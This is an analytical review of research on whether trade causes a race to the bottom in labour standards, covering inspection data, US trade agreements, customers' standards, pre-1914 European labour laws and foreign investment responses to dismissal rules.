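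Whether enforcement reduces employment is more disputed. Ronconi and Raphael cite studies that found job losses in Russia and Mexico and others that found none in Costa Rica and India. They put most trust in an American study that compared about 400 California firms chosen at random for safety inspections with 400 eligible firms that inspectors did not visit. Safety improved in the inspected firms, with no sign of job losses or more closures. A Californian firm that receives a single inspection is in a different position from a clothing exporter deciding between two countries, so the result may not apply to exporters. If it does, governments that withhold inspectors to protect jobs are mistaken, but their belief is enough to sustain a race to the bottom.

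### Too few inspectors, or too little will

A poor country may inspect little because it cannot afford to. The table gives this explanation some support, but the number of inspectors is only part of the problem. Dividing inspections by inspectors gives about 8 visits per inspector each year in low-income countries, 60 to 70 in middle-income countries and 113 in high-income ones. These figures are rough, since the two averages may not cover exactly the same countries. Eight visits a year could mean that inspectors have no vehicles or fuel, or that ministry officials do not want them to inspect.

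IZA World of Labor's *Enforcement of labor regulations in developing countries* argues that a lack of resources cannot fully explain weak enforcement, and that withholding sanctions can be a politician's best strategy. The reasons need not involve foreign competition. Enforcement means paying inspectors and losing informal jobs before the next election, while safer workplaces take longer to appear. Ronconi and Raphael report that a study of close local elections in Brazil found that mayors from the left-wing Workers' Party slowed down labour inspections, even though the national government runs them.

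Labour enforcement also depends on how a country organises its civil service. Dewey and Ronconi (2023), in *Weberian Civil Service and Labor Enforcement*, compared counts of inspections and fines across countries and found more enforcement where officials are professional and independent of politicians. In the 1990s, for example, the Dominican Republic began to recruit inspectors by competitive examination and gave them secure jobs, and Ronconi and Raphael report that inspections increased significantly. A shortage of money or a wish to attract exporters does not fully explain why a ministry would replace its inspectors after each election.

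Almeida and Ronconi (2012), in *The Enforcement of Labor Law in the Developing World*, studied firms in 72 developing countries and found that inspectors were more likely to visit large firms than small ones, and less likely to visit firms with many low-skilled workers. Ronconi and Raphael add that inspectorates mostly leave unregistered firms alone. Exporters and foreign-owned factories tend to be large and registered, so if a government withheld inspectors mainly to please them, inspections would probably follow something closer to the opposite pattern.

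That is evidence against a simple version of the enforcement race, but it isn't decisive. Large firms are easier to find and more likely to have a union that calls the inspector. In Latin America, inspectors are 30% more likely to visit a registered firm if it has a union. A government could still be inspecting exporters less than other large firms. Low-skilled work is also common in clothing factories, so the lower rate of inspection there might partly reflect a wish to protect exports.

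Better data could separate the two explanations, because they make different predictions:

| Evidence | If the government lacks money | If it is courting business |
|---|---|---|
| Public revenue rises | Inspections rise | Inspections stay low |
| Exporters and similar domestic firms | Inspectors visit both equally rarely | Inspectors avoid exporters |
| Violations that inspectors find | Officials impose the fines they can | Officials waive fines for favoured firms |
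| A competitor cuts enforcement | No response | Inspections fall soon afterwards |
| Costly and cheap rules | Officials neglect both | Officials neglect the costly ones most |

The last two rows matter most for judging whether there is a race, because a government might spare a politically connected mine owner regardless of what other countries did. The international statistics allow few of these comparisons. In January 2024 the ILO's database had figures on inspectors and inspections for 83 countries, most of them developed, and nothing on penalties. According to IZA World of Labor, very little is known about the fines developing countries impose or whether they collect them.

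Export processing zones would be a good place to compare enforcement at exporters and other firms. A government that wanted to favour exporters could enforce labour law weakly inside the zone and inspect normally elsewhere. National totals would hardly change, so a study like Ronconi's could miss it. A better test would compare inspections, fines and underpayment per worker inside the zone with those at factories outside it of the same size and in the same industry. Comparing the zone with the whole economy would be misleading, since most of the economy consists of small firms that inspectors seldom visit.

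### From a side agreement to binding duties

Rich importing countries have tried to strengthen labour law enforcement by making market access depend on it. The United States has done this with increasing force in its trade agreements with Latin America. *U.S. Free Trade Agreements and Enforcement of Labor Law in Latin America* (Dewan and Ronconi, 2014) traces the development of these agreements from the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) of 1994.

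NAFTA's side agreement on labour allowed sanctions only when a country persistently failed to enforce its rules on safety, child labour or minimum wages, and only if the violation was related to trade. Disputes over the right to organise could go no further than consultations between ministers (Congressional Research Service, *Labor Enforcement Issues in U.S. FTAs*, 2023).

The agreement with Chile, which took effect in 2004, moved labour into the main text, but required each country only to "strive to ensure" that its laws protected core rights. It capped penalties at $15 million a year, adjusted for inflation. Under CAFTA-DR, a similar agreement with five Central American countries and the Dominican Republic, the only labour duty that the United States could enforce through dispute settlement was that each country apply its own labour law. This duty addresses the enforcement race quite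 precisely, since it requires a government to apply whatever labour laws it chooses to have.

In its agreement with Peru, the United States replaced "strive to ensure" with a duty to adopt and maintain the labour protections, opened the entire labour chapter to dispute settlement and dropped the special limits on penalties. It also required Colombia to act before the Obama administration would send that country's agreement to Congress, under a plan of more than 25 measures with deadlines between April and December 2011. Colombia hired many more inspectors that year. Additional inspectors raised compliance among Colombia's registered firms but made no difference in the informal sector.

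### More inspections, but not everywhere

Dewan and Ronconi tested whether these agreements increased enforcement. They compared ten countries that signed with the United States between 2000 and 2012 with fifteen countries in the region that did not. They counted Mexico as a non-signer because its agreement was older. They used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in non-signing countries from the change in signing ones to remove trends shared by the whole region.

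Signing was associated with 10 to 12 more inspectors per million workers and 2.3 to 3.4 more inspections per thousand, which Dewan and Ronconi translate into increases of about 20% and 60%. With their full set of controls, the plausible range for the increase in inspections runs from about zero to almost 5 per thousand, so the 60% is very uncertain. They also lacked inspection figures for 137 of 325 country-years and had complete data on both measures only for Brazil and Costa Rica.

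The timing makes the result for inspections more convincing than the result for inspectors. In the three years before signature, signing countries' inspections hardly changed relative to other countries'. They then rose by about a third within three years. The number of inspectors had already risen by 16% relative to non-signers before the year of signature. Dewan and Ronconi think governments hired the extra inspectors during the negotiations, which fits the Colombian case. The increase could also be part of an earlier trend that would have continued without an agreement.

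Countries differed widely from the average. El Salvador and Panama each gained more than 50 inspectors per million workers between 2000–2003 and 2009–2012. Half of the signing countries ended up with fewer inspectors per worker. Guatemala lost about 16 per million, and in Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Honduras and Nicaragua the labour force grew faster than the inspectorate. Most of the growth in inspections came from each inspector making more visits, perhaps because several governments provided training, computers and vehicles. The United States paid for some of this support in the CAFTA-DR countries, though its main programme spent only $13.4 million between 2003 and 2008.

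NAFTA does not seem to have had the same effect as later agreements. Federal inspections per worker in Mexico fell slightly after 1994, about as much as they did in Brazil, which had no such agreement. In Chile they rose substantially in the same decade, long before its agreement with the United States. Mexico did impose more fines, but from a base of only two per million workers. Dewan and Ronconi had no data on inspections by Mexico's state governments, and call these calculations rough. In the published version of their study (2018), they suggest that strict wording and American funding explain why later agreements did better.

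The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement, which replaced NAFTA in 2020, has a rapid response mechanism that lets the United States act against a single Mexican factory that denies workers their union rights. Researchers judging the mechanism's effect would have to look beyond the factories named in complaints, because Mexico could settle each case without enforcing the law any better elsewhere. Mexico also overhauled its labour law in 2019, so simply comparing the years before and after the agreement would not separate the effects of the two changes.

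### Stronger laws and uncertain practice

More inspections do not guarantee better treatment of workers. Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso looked for effects on labour rights themselves, using the CIRIGHTS scores. Earlier researchers had mostly recorded only whether a trade agreement mentioned labour, which puts very different texts in one category. Chile's agreement with Japan has a single cooperation clause, on raising public awareness of labour law, while its agreement with the European Union sets up committees, consultations and regular reviews. Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso therefore measured depth as the share of possible labour topics covered by a country's most demanding agreements. They also separated binding agreements, which have a procedure for settling labour disputes, from the rest.

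Non-binding provisions had no clear effect. An increase of one standard deviation in the depth of binding provisions raised a country's labour law score by 0.59 points out of 14. For labour practices, the estimate was 0.13 points and not statistically significant. Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso conclude that binding provisions widen the gap between law and practice by improving the law without changing practice.

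The first part of that conclusion is better supported than the rest. The plausible range for practices runs from about −0.4 to 0.65 points, so practices may have improved as much as law did. The estimate for the gap is significant only at the 10% level. Still, others have found the same contrast. Sari, Raess and Kucera, cited in Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso's literature review, found that cooperation provisions reduced violations in law but not in practice. Kareem (2024) even found more violations in practice under American and European agreements. *Internationalization of Sources of Labor Law*, a legal study of the Americas, also describes law changing faster than practice.

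A 2025 study by Bazillier and Rana is an exception. It found that law and practice both improved where agreements created institutions for cooperation. Enforceable provisions led countries to ratify more ILO conventions but did not reduce violations. If that holds up, a lack of capacity would seem to be a large part of the problem, since joint institutions can provide training and advice, which the threat of a penalty cannot.

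American agreements brought more inspections, but labour practices did not clearly improve. One possible reason is that inspectors mostly visit registered firms, where violations are less common. Another is that inspectors who make more visits find more violations, and better reporting can hold a country's score down.

Countries with weak labour rights may face tougher demands in negotiations, which would make binding provisions look less effective than they are. To correct for this, Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso used an instrument that predicts each country's provisions from how often its trading partners include such provisions in agreements with others. But some of those others are the country's competitors, so the instrument, like Im and McLaren's for foreign investment, could affect a country's standards through competition. It is fully valid only if governments do not respond to their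 competitors, and the race-to-the-bottom debate is about whether they do.

Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso also tested the role of trade itself, in regressions with country and year effects. When trade grew by 10 percentage points of national income, the score for labour law rose by about 0.08 points, and practices showed no clear change. A race to the bottom in law would have lowered the law score. But when they used Kucera and Sari's scores for union rights instead, more trade was associated with worse laws and better practices. Neither set of scores shows the worsening of practices that a race to the bottom in enforcement would produce.

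### When Washington threatens to withdraw access

The United States has also used a unilateral programme, the Generalized System of Preferences (GSP), which lets developing countries export many goods to it duty-free. It can withdraw this privilege over labour abuses. In *Enforcing International Labor Law with Trade Incentives*, a 2025 note in the *Harvard International Law Journal*, Lyall matched 53 enforcement cases with changes in labour conditions in the accused countries. Independent unions, freedom from forced labour and equality at work improved in about half of them.

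The figure of half is hard to interpret without a comparison, since some countries would have improved anyway. Lyall therefore used a synthetic control method, which uses countries that did not face a case to estimate what would have happened without one. He found evidence that the cases may have caused the improvements.

Lyall found that political alignment with the United States, measured by similar voting in the UN General Assembly, predicted the success of these cases better than a country's dependence on the trade benefits at stake. He infers that the cases work more through reputation and strategic interaction than through outright coercion. Another possible reading is that governments did not believe the economic threat. Mosley, in *How the United States Can Devise Trade Agreements to Benefit People*, reports that countries with worse labour rights were more likely to face a threat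 of losing their GSP benefits altogether, but that labour abuses did not make the United States more likely to exclude particular products. An exporter could reasonably conclude that its labour record had little effect on whether its goods would lose their preference.

Vietnam's experience suggests that a large enough economic reward can make a government more willing to accept labour conditions. Its government at first resisted the labour terms of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a planned trade agreement among Pacific countries. According to Mosley, the government came to see access to export markets as reason enough to accept independent unions. The United States then withdrew from the agreement in January 2017, which removed much of the reward.

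### Can trade conditions reveal a race?

If a government sends out more inspectors once market access depends on it, it could have done so earlier, at least with the help that came with the trade agreement. This is evidence against the view that poor countries cannot enforce their labour laws. But it does not show that the government had held back for fear of competitors, because a government that had merely neglected its inspectorate would respond to the same reward.

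When a trade condition fails, the reason is also hard to identify. A government may ignore the condition because the penalty is small, because it lacks inspectors, or because it expects to lose more business by enforcing the law than by losing a tariff preference. Only the last reason involves competition. A government might also pass laws that its trading partner can easily check but leave actual practice unchanged, which would fit the results of Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso whether or not there is a race to the bottom.

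Trade conditions that bind several competitors at once offer a better test. If each government keeps enforcement weak because it fears competition from its neighbours, an agreement that binds them all should work better than one that binds a single country. CAFTA-DR bound six countries in one region, while Chile, Peru, Colombia and Panama signed alone. In Dewan and Ronconi's figures, five of the six CAFTA-DR countries ended up with fewer inspectors per worker. They report no such fall in the four countries that signed alone, so their figures do not show the expected advantage of binding competitors together.

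Ten countries are too few to settle the matter, and the agreements differed in other ways. Peru and Colombia, for instance, faced stricter terms. Governments in the CAFTA-DR countries may also have worried less about competition from each other than from clothing exporters in Asia, which the agreement did not bind.

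## Studies of whom a country trades with

An exporting country may raise its labour standards to keep a foreign customer even if no trade agreement requires it to. This would be a California effect, a term the political scientist David Vogel coined in 1995 for the spread of California's limits on car exhaust. California bought so many cars that manufacturers elsewhere had to meet its limits, and many built all their cars to the stricter standard because making one version was cheaper than making two. Germany's car industry sent half of its American exports to California. Once it had paid for cleaner engines, it lobbied for equally strict rules at home and in the rest of the European Community so that dirtier imports could not undercut it.

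If labour standards spread in the same way, how much a country trades may matter less than who its customers are. The cross-country studies found mixed results for the amount of trade.

### Three conditions

Greenhill and colleagues take three conditions for a California effect from Vogel. The importing market must be large, or exporters could ignore it without losing much. It must have campaigners strong enough to win high standards and make importers care about them. The standards must also be easy to check.

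Labour standards meet the first condition fairly well, because rich countries buy most of what developing countries export and, on average, protect workers better. They plausibly meet the second too, because human rights groups want to expose abuses abroad, as do unions that want to protect local factories from cheap imports.

The third condition is the difficult one. An inspector in California can test the exhaust of an imported car because the emissions limit is a product standard, a rule about the good itself. Most labour standards are process standards, which concern how people make a good, and an inspector can't tell from a shirt whether the factory dismisses union organisers. WTO rules also generally forbid governments to block imports because of how they were made, with an exception for prison labour.

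Much of the pressure therefore has to come from companies that fear for their reputation. The standard example is Nike, which in 2008 had fewer than 25,000 employees but bought from more than 700 factories that employed about 700,000 people in 47 countries. When campaigners publicised abuses at its suppliers in the 1990s, Nike first denied responsibility, then began auditing the factories and later published a list of them. Studies of firms are needed to show whether buyers like Nike reward better treatment of workers.

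Greenhill and colleagues expected customers to influence labour laws more than labour practices. Anyone abroad can read a statute, but checking whether employers obey it means visiting factories. Passing a law also usually costs a government less than enforcing one.

### Ninety exporters and their customers

To test this, Greenhill and colleagues calculated the average labour score of each country's customers, weighted by how much each one buys:

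customers' average(i) = sum over all customers j of [score(j) × exports from i to j / total exports of i]

Suppose a country sends 60% of its exports to a customer with a score of 26, 30% to one with 22 and 10% to one with 12. Its customers' average score, weighted by exports, is 15.6 + 6.6 + 1.2 = 23.4. If the country moves 20% of its total exports from the first customer to the third, the average falls to 20.6, although none of the customers has changed its laws.

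A country's labour-law score can differ widely from the average score of its customers. In 2002 the Democratic Republic of Congo scored 10.25 for its labour laws, while its customers averaged 27.4, mainly because Belgium bought 68% of its exports. Thailand, with a score of 21, was close to its customers' average of 22.

The study covers 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002 and uses Mosley and Uno's scores for collective labour rights. The regressions control for total trade, foreign investment, income, population, democracy, civil war and trade agreements with human rights conditions, as well as each country's own earlier score. The table shows how much a country's score rises when its customers' average rises by one point:

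| | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Labour laws** | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| **Labour practices** | 0.08 (not significant) | 0.07 (not significant) | 0.13 |

Neither total trade nor foreign investment had a significant effect on labour laws, which supports the idea that whom a country exports to matters more than how much it trades.

Greenhill and colleagues say the effect on laws shows a high degree of sensitivity, partly because they give the standard deviation of the law scores as only 2.3 points. In their summary statistics, however, the standard deviation is 5.7 for the law scores and 2.3 for the customers' average. A one-standard-deviation rise in the customers' average would thus go with a rise of about 0.67 points in labour laws after three years, or 12% of a standard deviation. The effect builds up because each year's score depends partly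 on the last. Using the one-year estimates, a lasting one-point rise among customers would eventually raise a country's laws by 0.20 / (1 − 0.64), or about 0.56 points.

### Colonies, competitors and customers

These results come from a random-effects model, which uses differences between countries as well as changes within them. Its estimates are reliable only if a country's unmeasured characteristics are unrelated to who its customers are. Greenhill and colleagues chose it because the average for a country's customers differs far more between countries than it changes over time, but they concede that the assumption may be unrealistic. A former French colony, for example, may have inherited both a French-style labour code and French customers.

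Country fixed effects would deal with this, but Greenhill and colleagues mention significant results with them only for a model without income and population. This omission could matter because both rose steadily in the sample while countries' labour scores and the average scores of their customers fell. Some of the remaining link could therefore reflect trends that merely coincided.

Other checks make the result for laws more convincing. It held when Greenhill and colleagues controlled for labour rights in countries with the same colonial history, language or religion, although they had these data for little more than half of their observations. It also held when they added year effects, which hardly changed the coefficient (0.29). The result for practices held in neither check, and adding year effects reduced its coefficient from 0.13 to 0.02. These results give little evidence that customers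 change how employers and police treat unions in practice.

Causation might also run the other way, if importers avoid countries with poor labour rights. Greenhill and colleagues therefore replaced each country's actual exports with those predicted from distance, economic size, common language and similar factors. The results for laws were much the same. But colonial ties are among those factors, so this check does not address the inherited labour code.

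A race to the bottom could also produce a positive link, as Greenhill and colleagues acknowledge. The coefficient shows that countries' standards become more like their customers', for better or worse, and a significant minority of the countries sold mainly to markets with lower standards than their own. Greenhill and colleagues think a downward pull on laws is unlikely, since a government has little reason to rewrite its labour code for a customer that does not care about it. They find it more plausible that the government would stop enforcing the code. Their argument is reasonable, but they did not test it by separating rises in customers' average standards from falls, as Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi later did for competitors.

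A country's customers can also be its competitors. In 2002 Honduras sent half of its exports to the United States, 12% to El Salvador and 7% to Guatemala. All three Central American countries sew clothes for American buyers. If Honduras weakened its labour laws because El Salvador had done so, this race to the bottom could appear in the regression as a California effect.

The median customers' average also fell between 1985 and 2002. By the study's estimate, changes among customers would therefore have weakened the typical country's labour laws slightly. Greenhill and colleagues suggest that trade softened the decline in labour rights, but they are comparing the actual world with one in which developing countries sold less to protective customers.

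### A threshold for human rights

Customers' standards may have to reach a threshold before they improve an exporter's practices. Cao, Greenhill and Prakash, in *Where Is the Tipping Point?*, looked for such a threshold in the spread of human rights practices among 136 countries between 1982 and 2004. They reasoned that weak pressure from abroad would achieve nothing, because abuses are often rooted in a society's customs and political institutions. They found that trade spreads better practices only if a country's customers, on average, respect human rights enough.

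The *Online Appendix for Where is the Tipping Point?* gives the main measure as physical integrity rights, meaning protection from abuses such as torture and political killing. A government may find it easier to let a union register than to reform its secret police, so any threshold for labour rights could be much lower.

A threshold would also change the effect of losing strict customers. Suppose customers have no influence until their average reaches 20. An exporter whose customers' average drops from 24 to 18 would lose the upward pressure on its standards, but a further drop from 18 to 12 would make no difference. In the straight-line model of Greenhill and colleagues, each of these 6-point drops lowers the exporter's predicted standards by the same amount.

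### Selling to China

Adolph, Quince and Prakash (2016), in *The Shanghai Effect*, asked whether the growth of African exports to China lowered labour standards in Africa. China's standards were well below those of most other large importers, and below those of many African countries. It also had no independent unions or free press to embarrass importers, and its government tended not to interfere in its trading partners' internal affairs. African exporters might cut standards because Chinese buyers push for low prices, or because the customers who had demanded better standards now matter less.

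The effect depends on which customers China replaces. Adolph and colleagues give the example of a country that exports ten units: two to a customer with a labour score of 10, two to China (score 15), two to a customer with 24 and four to one with 27.5. Its customers' average is 20.8. It then sends China one more unit:

| Where the extra unit comes from | New customers' average |
|---|---|
| Additional production | 20.3 |
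| All other customers, in proportion to what they buy | 20.1 |
| The customer with the lowest standards | 21.3 |
| The customer with the highest standards | 19.6 |

In the third case, selling more to China improves the average, because the customer it replaces is even worse.

Adolph and colleagues then estimated the influence of customers on labour practices in 49 African countries from 1986 to 2002. A one-point rise in the customers' average score was associated with a rise of 0.15 points in a country's own score the next year, or 0.18 with country fixed effects. Using fixed effects seems to address the objection to random effects, but that model also omits income and population. Neither model includes year effects, and including them removed the link with practices in the earlier study.

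The effect accumulates, so a lasting one-point fall in the customers' average would eventually lower the score for practices by about a third of a point. Even in the worst case in the table, the country would lose only about 0.4 points on a 27.5-point scale.

To see what this meant for actual countries, Adolph and colleagues simulated the years 1995 to 2002 as if 43 African countries had already been exporting to China at their 2009 levels. If China had replaced the customers with the highest standards, labour practices would have been at least half a point worse in nine countries, with the largest declines in Mauritania, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Zambia. If China had replaced the customers with the lowest standards, labour practices would have improved slightly in some countries and worsened slightly in others. They conclude that the effect was small for Africa as a whole and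 moderate in a handful of countries.

The simulation estimates the size of a downward effect by assuming, without testing, that customers influence standards equally in both directions. It uses a coefficient estimated from all customers to represent China's influence. When Adolph and colleagues estimated China's influence separately, the coefficient was larger (0.38) but too imprecise to distinguish from zero at the 5% level. If customers raise standards only when their own are strict enough, the simulation could also overstate the harm in countries whose customers never reached that threshold.

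A further reason for doubt is that most African exports to China were raw materials, such as Mauritania's iron and Zambia's copper. Greenhill and colleagues expected customers to exert more pressure over branded goods, since campaigners can organise a boycott of a shoe company more easily than of a copper buyer. If European buyers of Zambian copper never asked about union rights, switching to Chinese buyers would have done little to reduce the pressure on Zambia. African labour practices were also already getting worse on average before 2002, when exports to China began to grow much faster.

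### Labour laws in Europe before 1914

Before the First World War, governments could put pressure on their trading partners in ways that WTO rules now restrict. Huberman and Meissner studied whether trade helped spread labour laws in this period. They argue that a country risked losing access to its partners' markets if its labour laws fell behind theirs. This threat was more credible for specialised manufactures than for raw materials. A Swiss maker of fine silks could not easily replace its French customers. Canada's wheat exports, however, held up through a trade war with Germany from 1903 to 1910, because wheat could be sold elsewhere at the world price.

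Huberman and Meissner recorded when countries adopted five laws: factory inspection, a minimum working age of 12, a ban on night work for women, an 11-hour limit on women's working day, and compensation for accidents at work. Their main analysis compares 17 countries in pairs from 1881 to 1913. For each pair and year, they asked whether country A adopted a law that country B already had. When Belgium introduced accident compensation in 1903, this counted as convergence with France, which had introduced it in 1898, but not with Portugal, which did so only in 1913. They dropped a pair from the data once A had all of B's laws.

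They then tested whether convergence was more likely between countries that traded closely. Their measure of trade costs compares what two countries sell to each other with what they sell at home:

trade cost = [(home sales in A × home sales in B) / (exports from A to B × exports from B to A)]^(1/20) − 1

The more two countries trade with each other, the lower their trade cost. If a pair with a trade cost of 0.8 doubled its trade in both directions, the cost would fall to about 0.68. By one of Huberman and Meissner's main estimates, this would raise the chance of convergence in a given year by about 0.7 percentage points, compared with an average chance of roughly 8%. Trade therefore seems to have helped, but it was far from the main reason countries adopted these laws.

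The link also held with fixed effects for the country adopting the law. It appeared in Europe but not in the Americas or Australia, where higher voter turnout made convergence more likely. Huberman and Meissner attribute the difference to the New World's exports, which were mostly food and raw materials.

### Cheap laws and expensive ones

Trade made countries more likely to follow their partners on two of the five laws, factory inspection and accident compensation, but made no difference to the limits on women's and children's work. Reformers at the time regarded these limits as the costly laws. One observer estimated that a ban on night work would shorten the working day of 1.4 million European women by an average of two and a half hours. Accident compensation cost employers between about 0.7% and 3.1% of their wage bill. Messerschmidt and Janz found a similar division between cheap and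 costly protections a century later.

Huberman and Meissner's statistics show no effect of trade on costly labour laws, such as limits on night work and women's hours, but their most vivid example, Switzerland, fits this result poorly. In the early 1870s the Swiss government put off federal labour laws after cotton manufacturers warned that they would lose their markets if hours were limited. Germany and France limited women's hours in 1891 and 1892. Switzerland then began a trade war with France over tariffs, and suffered more from it, because France bought 18.6% of Swiss exports while Switzerland bought only 6% of French ones. Before the trade war ended, the Swiss agreed to restrict night work and to limit women to 11 hours a day. Switzerland may have been an exception, or it may have acted mainly for domestic reasons.

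The 1904 labour treaty between France and Italy is a clearer case of an importing country using access to its market as leverage. The treaty also suited Italy's liberal government, which could use the French demands to get around opponents of reform at home. At least in the short run, it seems to have improved Italian labour law more than its enforcement. Italy introduced factory inspection in 1906, but by 1914 it had only one inspector for every 52,000 workers, compared with one for every 6,600 in France.

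### A climb to the top, or the end of a chill?

Some of the statistical evidence is fragile. A single new law can count as convergence with many partners at once, so the 241 cases of convergence come from at most 85 laws. Huberman and Meissner allowed for this in one check and got similar results. But when they replaced the country pairs with a single variable that combined the laws of all a country's trading partners, much as Greenhill and colleagues do, the effect was small and its direction varied. They suspect that this variable is poorly measured. When they used trade as a share of national income instead of trade costs, the link was not statistically significant.

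Huberman and Meissner see no sign of a race to the bottom, since close trade never made countries less likely to adopt their partners' laws. But their method has trouble detecting one because it covers only partners that already had a law, while a government afraid of being undercut would worry about those that did not. None of the 17 countries repealed any of the five laws, but governments could also weaken rules that the data do not cover. In 1891 Finland lengthened the working day of 12- to 14-year-olds from 6.5 to 8.5 hours because its exporters had been losing out to foreign rivals. Sweden responded by raising the limit for 13-year-olds from 6 hours to 10. This race to the bottom between two neighbours does not appear in the data because it did not change the minimum working age.

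The main finding also fits regulatory chill. European countries often competed with the countries they sold to, especially in textiles, so a government may have waited to adopt a law until its main partners had it and the law no longer put its own manufacturers at a disadvantage. Switzerland's long delay over working hours looks like an example. If governments did wait for this reason, trade would have held labour laws back before it helped to spread them. The comparison of country pairs does not show that countries ended up with better laws than they would have had without trade, which is what a climb to the top would mean.

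Labour laws can advance while trade grows quickly, as they did between 1870 and 1913. Over that period the average cost of international trade fell by 23%, and most of Europe adopted most of the five laws. Workers may have gained less than this suggests, because studies tend to find that the laws mainly required what employers were already doing.

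## Whether investors and buyers punish or reward higher standards

In 1993 the American appliance maker Hoover moved a plant from Dijon in France to Cambuslang in Scotland, and one of its executives gave France's higher non-wage labour costs as a reason. Such cases fit the first step in the race-to-the-bottom claim, that firms favour places with weaker labour standards. The evidence supports this step for some protections and some kinds of business, but for others, better standards seem to make no difference or even to bring in orders.

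### Dismissal rules and foreign investment

Olney studied employment protection, the rules on dismissing workers. Kamata (2020), in *Labor Market Flexibility and Inward Foreign Direct Investment*, describes Olney's data, which cover 26 OECD countries. An OECD index scores each country's rules, including those on notice periods and severance pay, from 0 (least strict) to 6 (strictest). Olney measured foreign investment by the sales of American companies' affiliates in each country.

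Investment rose when countries loosened their rules, and the kinds that can move easily rose more. A plant that makes car parts for export could be in any of several countries, while a supermarket chain has to be where its customers live. The larger rise in mobile investment makes the result more convincing, because domestic booms that merely coincided with the reforms should have raised investment in supermarkets at least as much as in parts plants.

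Norbäck, Skedinger and Duanmu, in *Employment Protection and FDI Revisited* (2021), found an even sharper contrast among the affiliates of Swedish multinationals. Where dismissal rules were stricter, the multinationals set up fewer exporting affiliates, which employed fewer people and exported less. But affiliates that served only the local market employed more people and sold more, perhaps because strict rules also hold back their local rivals. A study that combined the two groups could find little effect on investment, even though the rules had changed what foreign firms did in the country.

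Olney also found that countries undercut each other. The strictness of a country's dismissal rules moved with that of its neighbours' rules. As with the spatial estimates for collective labour rights, shocks that hit many countries at once could distort this evidence. Dewit, Görg and Montagna (2003), in *Should I stay or should I go?*, note that most of the OECD countries that changed their employment protection between 1989 and 1998 loosened it, with France as the exception. Governments that followed the same economic advice would produce this pattern even if none wanted to undercut another. Still, investors in these countries did respond to the rules, so governments had something to gain by loosening them. This makes Olney's case for a race stronger than it would be from similarity alone.

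### How large is the effect, and where?

Kamata applied a method based on Olney's to 51 countries from 1985 to 2015, controlling for country and year effects. A 1% lower strictness score was associated with a 1.2% larger stock of foreign investment the following year. A version that allows investment to adjust slowly gives an increase of 0.46% in the first year and implies a long-run increase of about 1.8%.

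With instrumental variables, the estimate rises to 3.5%. Like Olney, Kamata used the share of workers who belong to unions as an instrument, reasoning that governments come under pressure to protect workers by law as unions shrink. Kamata also used the share of workers covered by collective agreements. But a country with a declining manufacturing sector might lose union members and foreign factories together, and the regression would then wrongly attribute the lost factories to the dismissal rules, so the lower estimates are probably a better guide.

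The effect came mostly from the 24 countries that had joined the OECD by 1985. Among the other 27, which include Brazil, India, Indonesia and Thailand, Kamata found no clear effect. The difference between the two groups is only suggestive. In the basic version, it narrowly missed significance even at the 10% level, and Kamata found no such difference when the countries were grouped by whether they had joined by 2000. Even so, it means the best evidence that investors avoid strict rules comes from rich countries, although much of the public argument is about poor ones.

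It also matters how researchers measure strictness. Kamata (2023), in *Foreign Direct Investment and Labor Market Flexibility in Host and Source Countries*, followed investment between pairs of countries from 2003 to 2019 and compared four measures:

| Measure for the host country | What it is based on | Link with the stock of FDI |
|---|---|---|
| Strictness of dismissal rules (0 to 6) | Laws | About 24% less for each extra point |
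| Whether labour regulations hinder business | Executives' opinions | About 14% more for a typical step towards flexibility |
| Ease of hiring and firing | Executives' opinions | About 13% more for a typical step towards flexibility |
| Cost of making a worker redundant | Weeks of salary | None |

A typical step here is one standard deviation. The last row is a problem for the theory because redundancy pay is the most direct measure of what a dismissal costs. Lower redundancy costs were in fact associated with larger annual investment flows, but flows are volatile and one big takeover can distort them. Executives in a country that is attracting investors may view its regulations more favourably, which could bias the opinion measures.

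Beata Javorcik and Mariana Spatareanu used similar indices in a 2005 study of individual firms' investments among 19 European countries. They found more investment where the host's labour market was more flexible than the investor's home market. In Kamata's data, the host's own flexibility mattered, but how it compared with the investor's home country made little difference to the stock of investment.

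### Why a firm would pay to be able to dismiss people

Dewit and colleagues give a simple model of why dismissal rules might matter even if wages are the same everywhere. A firm chooses a country before it knows how much it will sell next year. If demand turns out higher or lower than expected, it has to hire or dismiss workers, and strict rules make both expensive. Its expected profit over the two years is:

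expected profit = A² / 2 + v / (2 × (2 + λ)) − F

A is the gap between the most any customer would pay and the cost of making one unit, v is the variance of demand (how unpredictable it is), λ is the strictness of the rules, and F is the setup cost. Only the middle term depends on the rules. If v is 8, the middle term is 2 in a country with no restrictions (λ = 0) and 1 in a strict one (λ = 2), so strict rules cost the firm 1. If v is 2, they cost it 0.25, and if sales are perfectly predictable (v = 0), they cost it nothing.

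If setting up abroad costs an extra 0.5, a firm from the strict country would move to the flexible one when its demand is volatile and stay at home when demand is steady. Dismissal rules therefore matter more to a maker of fashion items, whose demand is volatile, than to a maker of hospital sheets.

The model makes a different prediction for a firm that already has a plant. Such a firm must pay its workers severance if it leaves, so strict rules at home can keep it there, an effect Dewit and colleagues call domestic anchorage. They tested both predictions on investment flows between OECD countries, using 277 country pairs in 1989 and 388 in 1998. Less investment went to countries whose rules were strict relative to the investor's home, and firms from strict countries invested less abroad. Because the tests compare countries within a single year, other lasting differences between them may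 explain part of the result. For example, the United States and Britain had some of the weakest rules in 1989, but their firms may have had many other reasons to invest abroad. Dewit, Görg and Yama Temouri later examined individual firms in 28 OECD countries between 1997 and 2007. KCG, a research centre in Kiel, reports that employment protection at home again affected firms' tendency to relocate.

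Loosening dismissal rules makes a country more attractive to foreign firms, but it also makes it cheaper for firms already there to leave, which weakens the case for undercutting other countries' standards. Olney's estimates measure only what foreign firms do, so they do not show whether the country gains jobs overall.

### Union rights seem to be different

Research on core labour rights gives little sign that investors prefer countries where those rights are weak. Kamata's review reports that Dani Rodrik (1996) found more foreign investment in countries with stricter labour standards, and that Kucera (2002) found investment was more likely to flow to countries with stronger union rights. Emmanuel Teitelbaum extended Kucera's test in 2010 and found no relationship. The study of 82 developing countries is closer to Kucera's result, as it found that multinationals invested more where governments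 respected labour rights.

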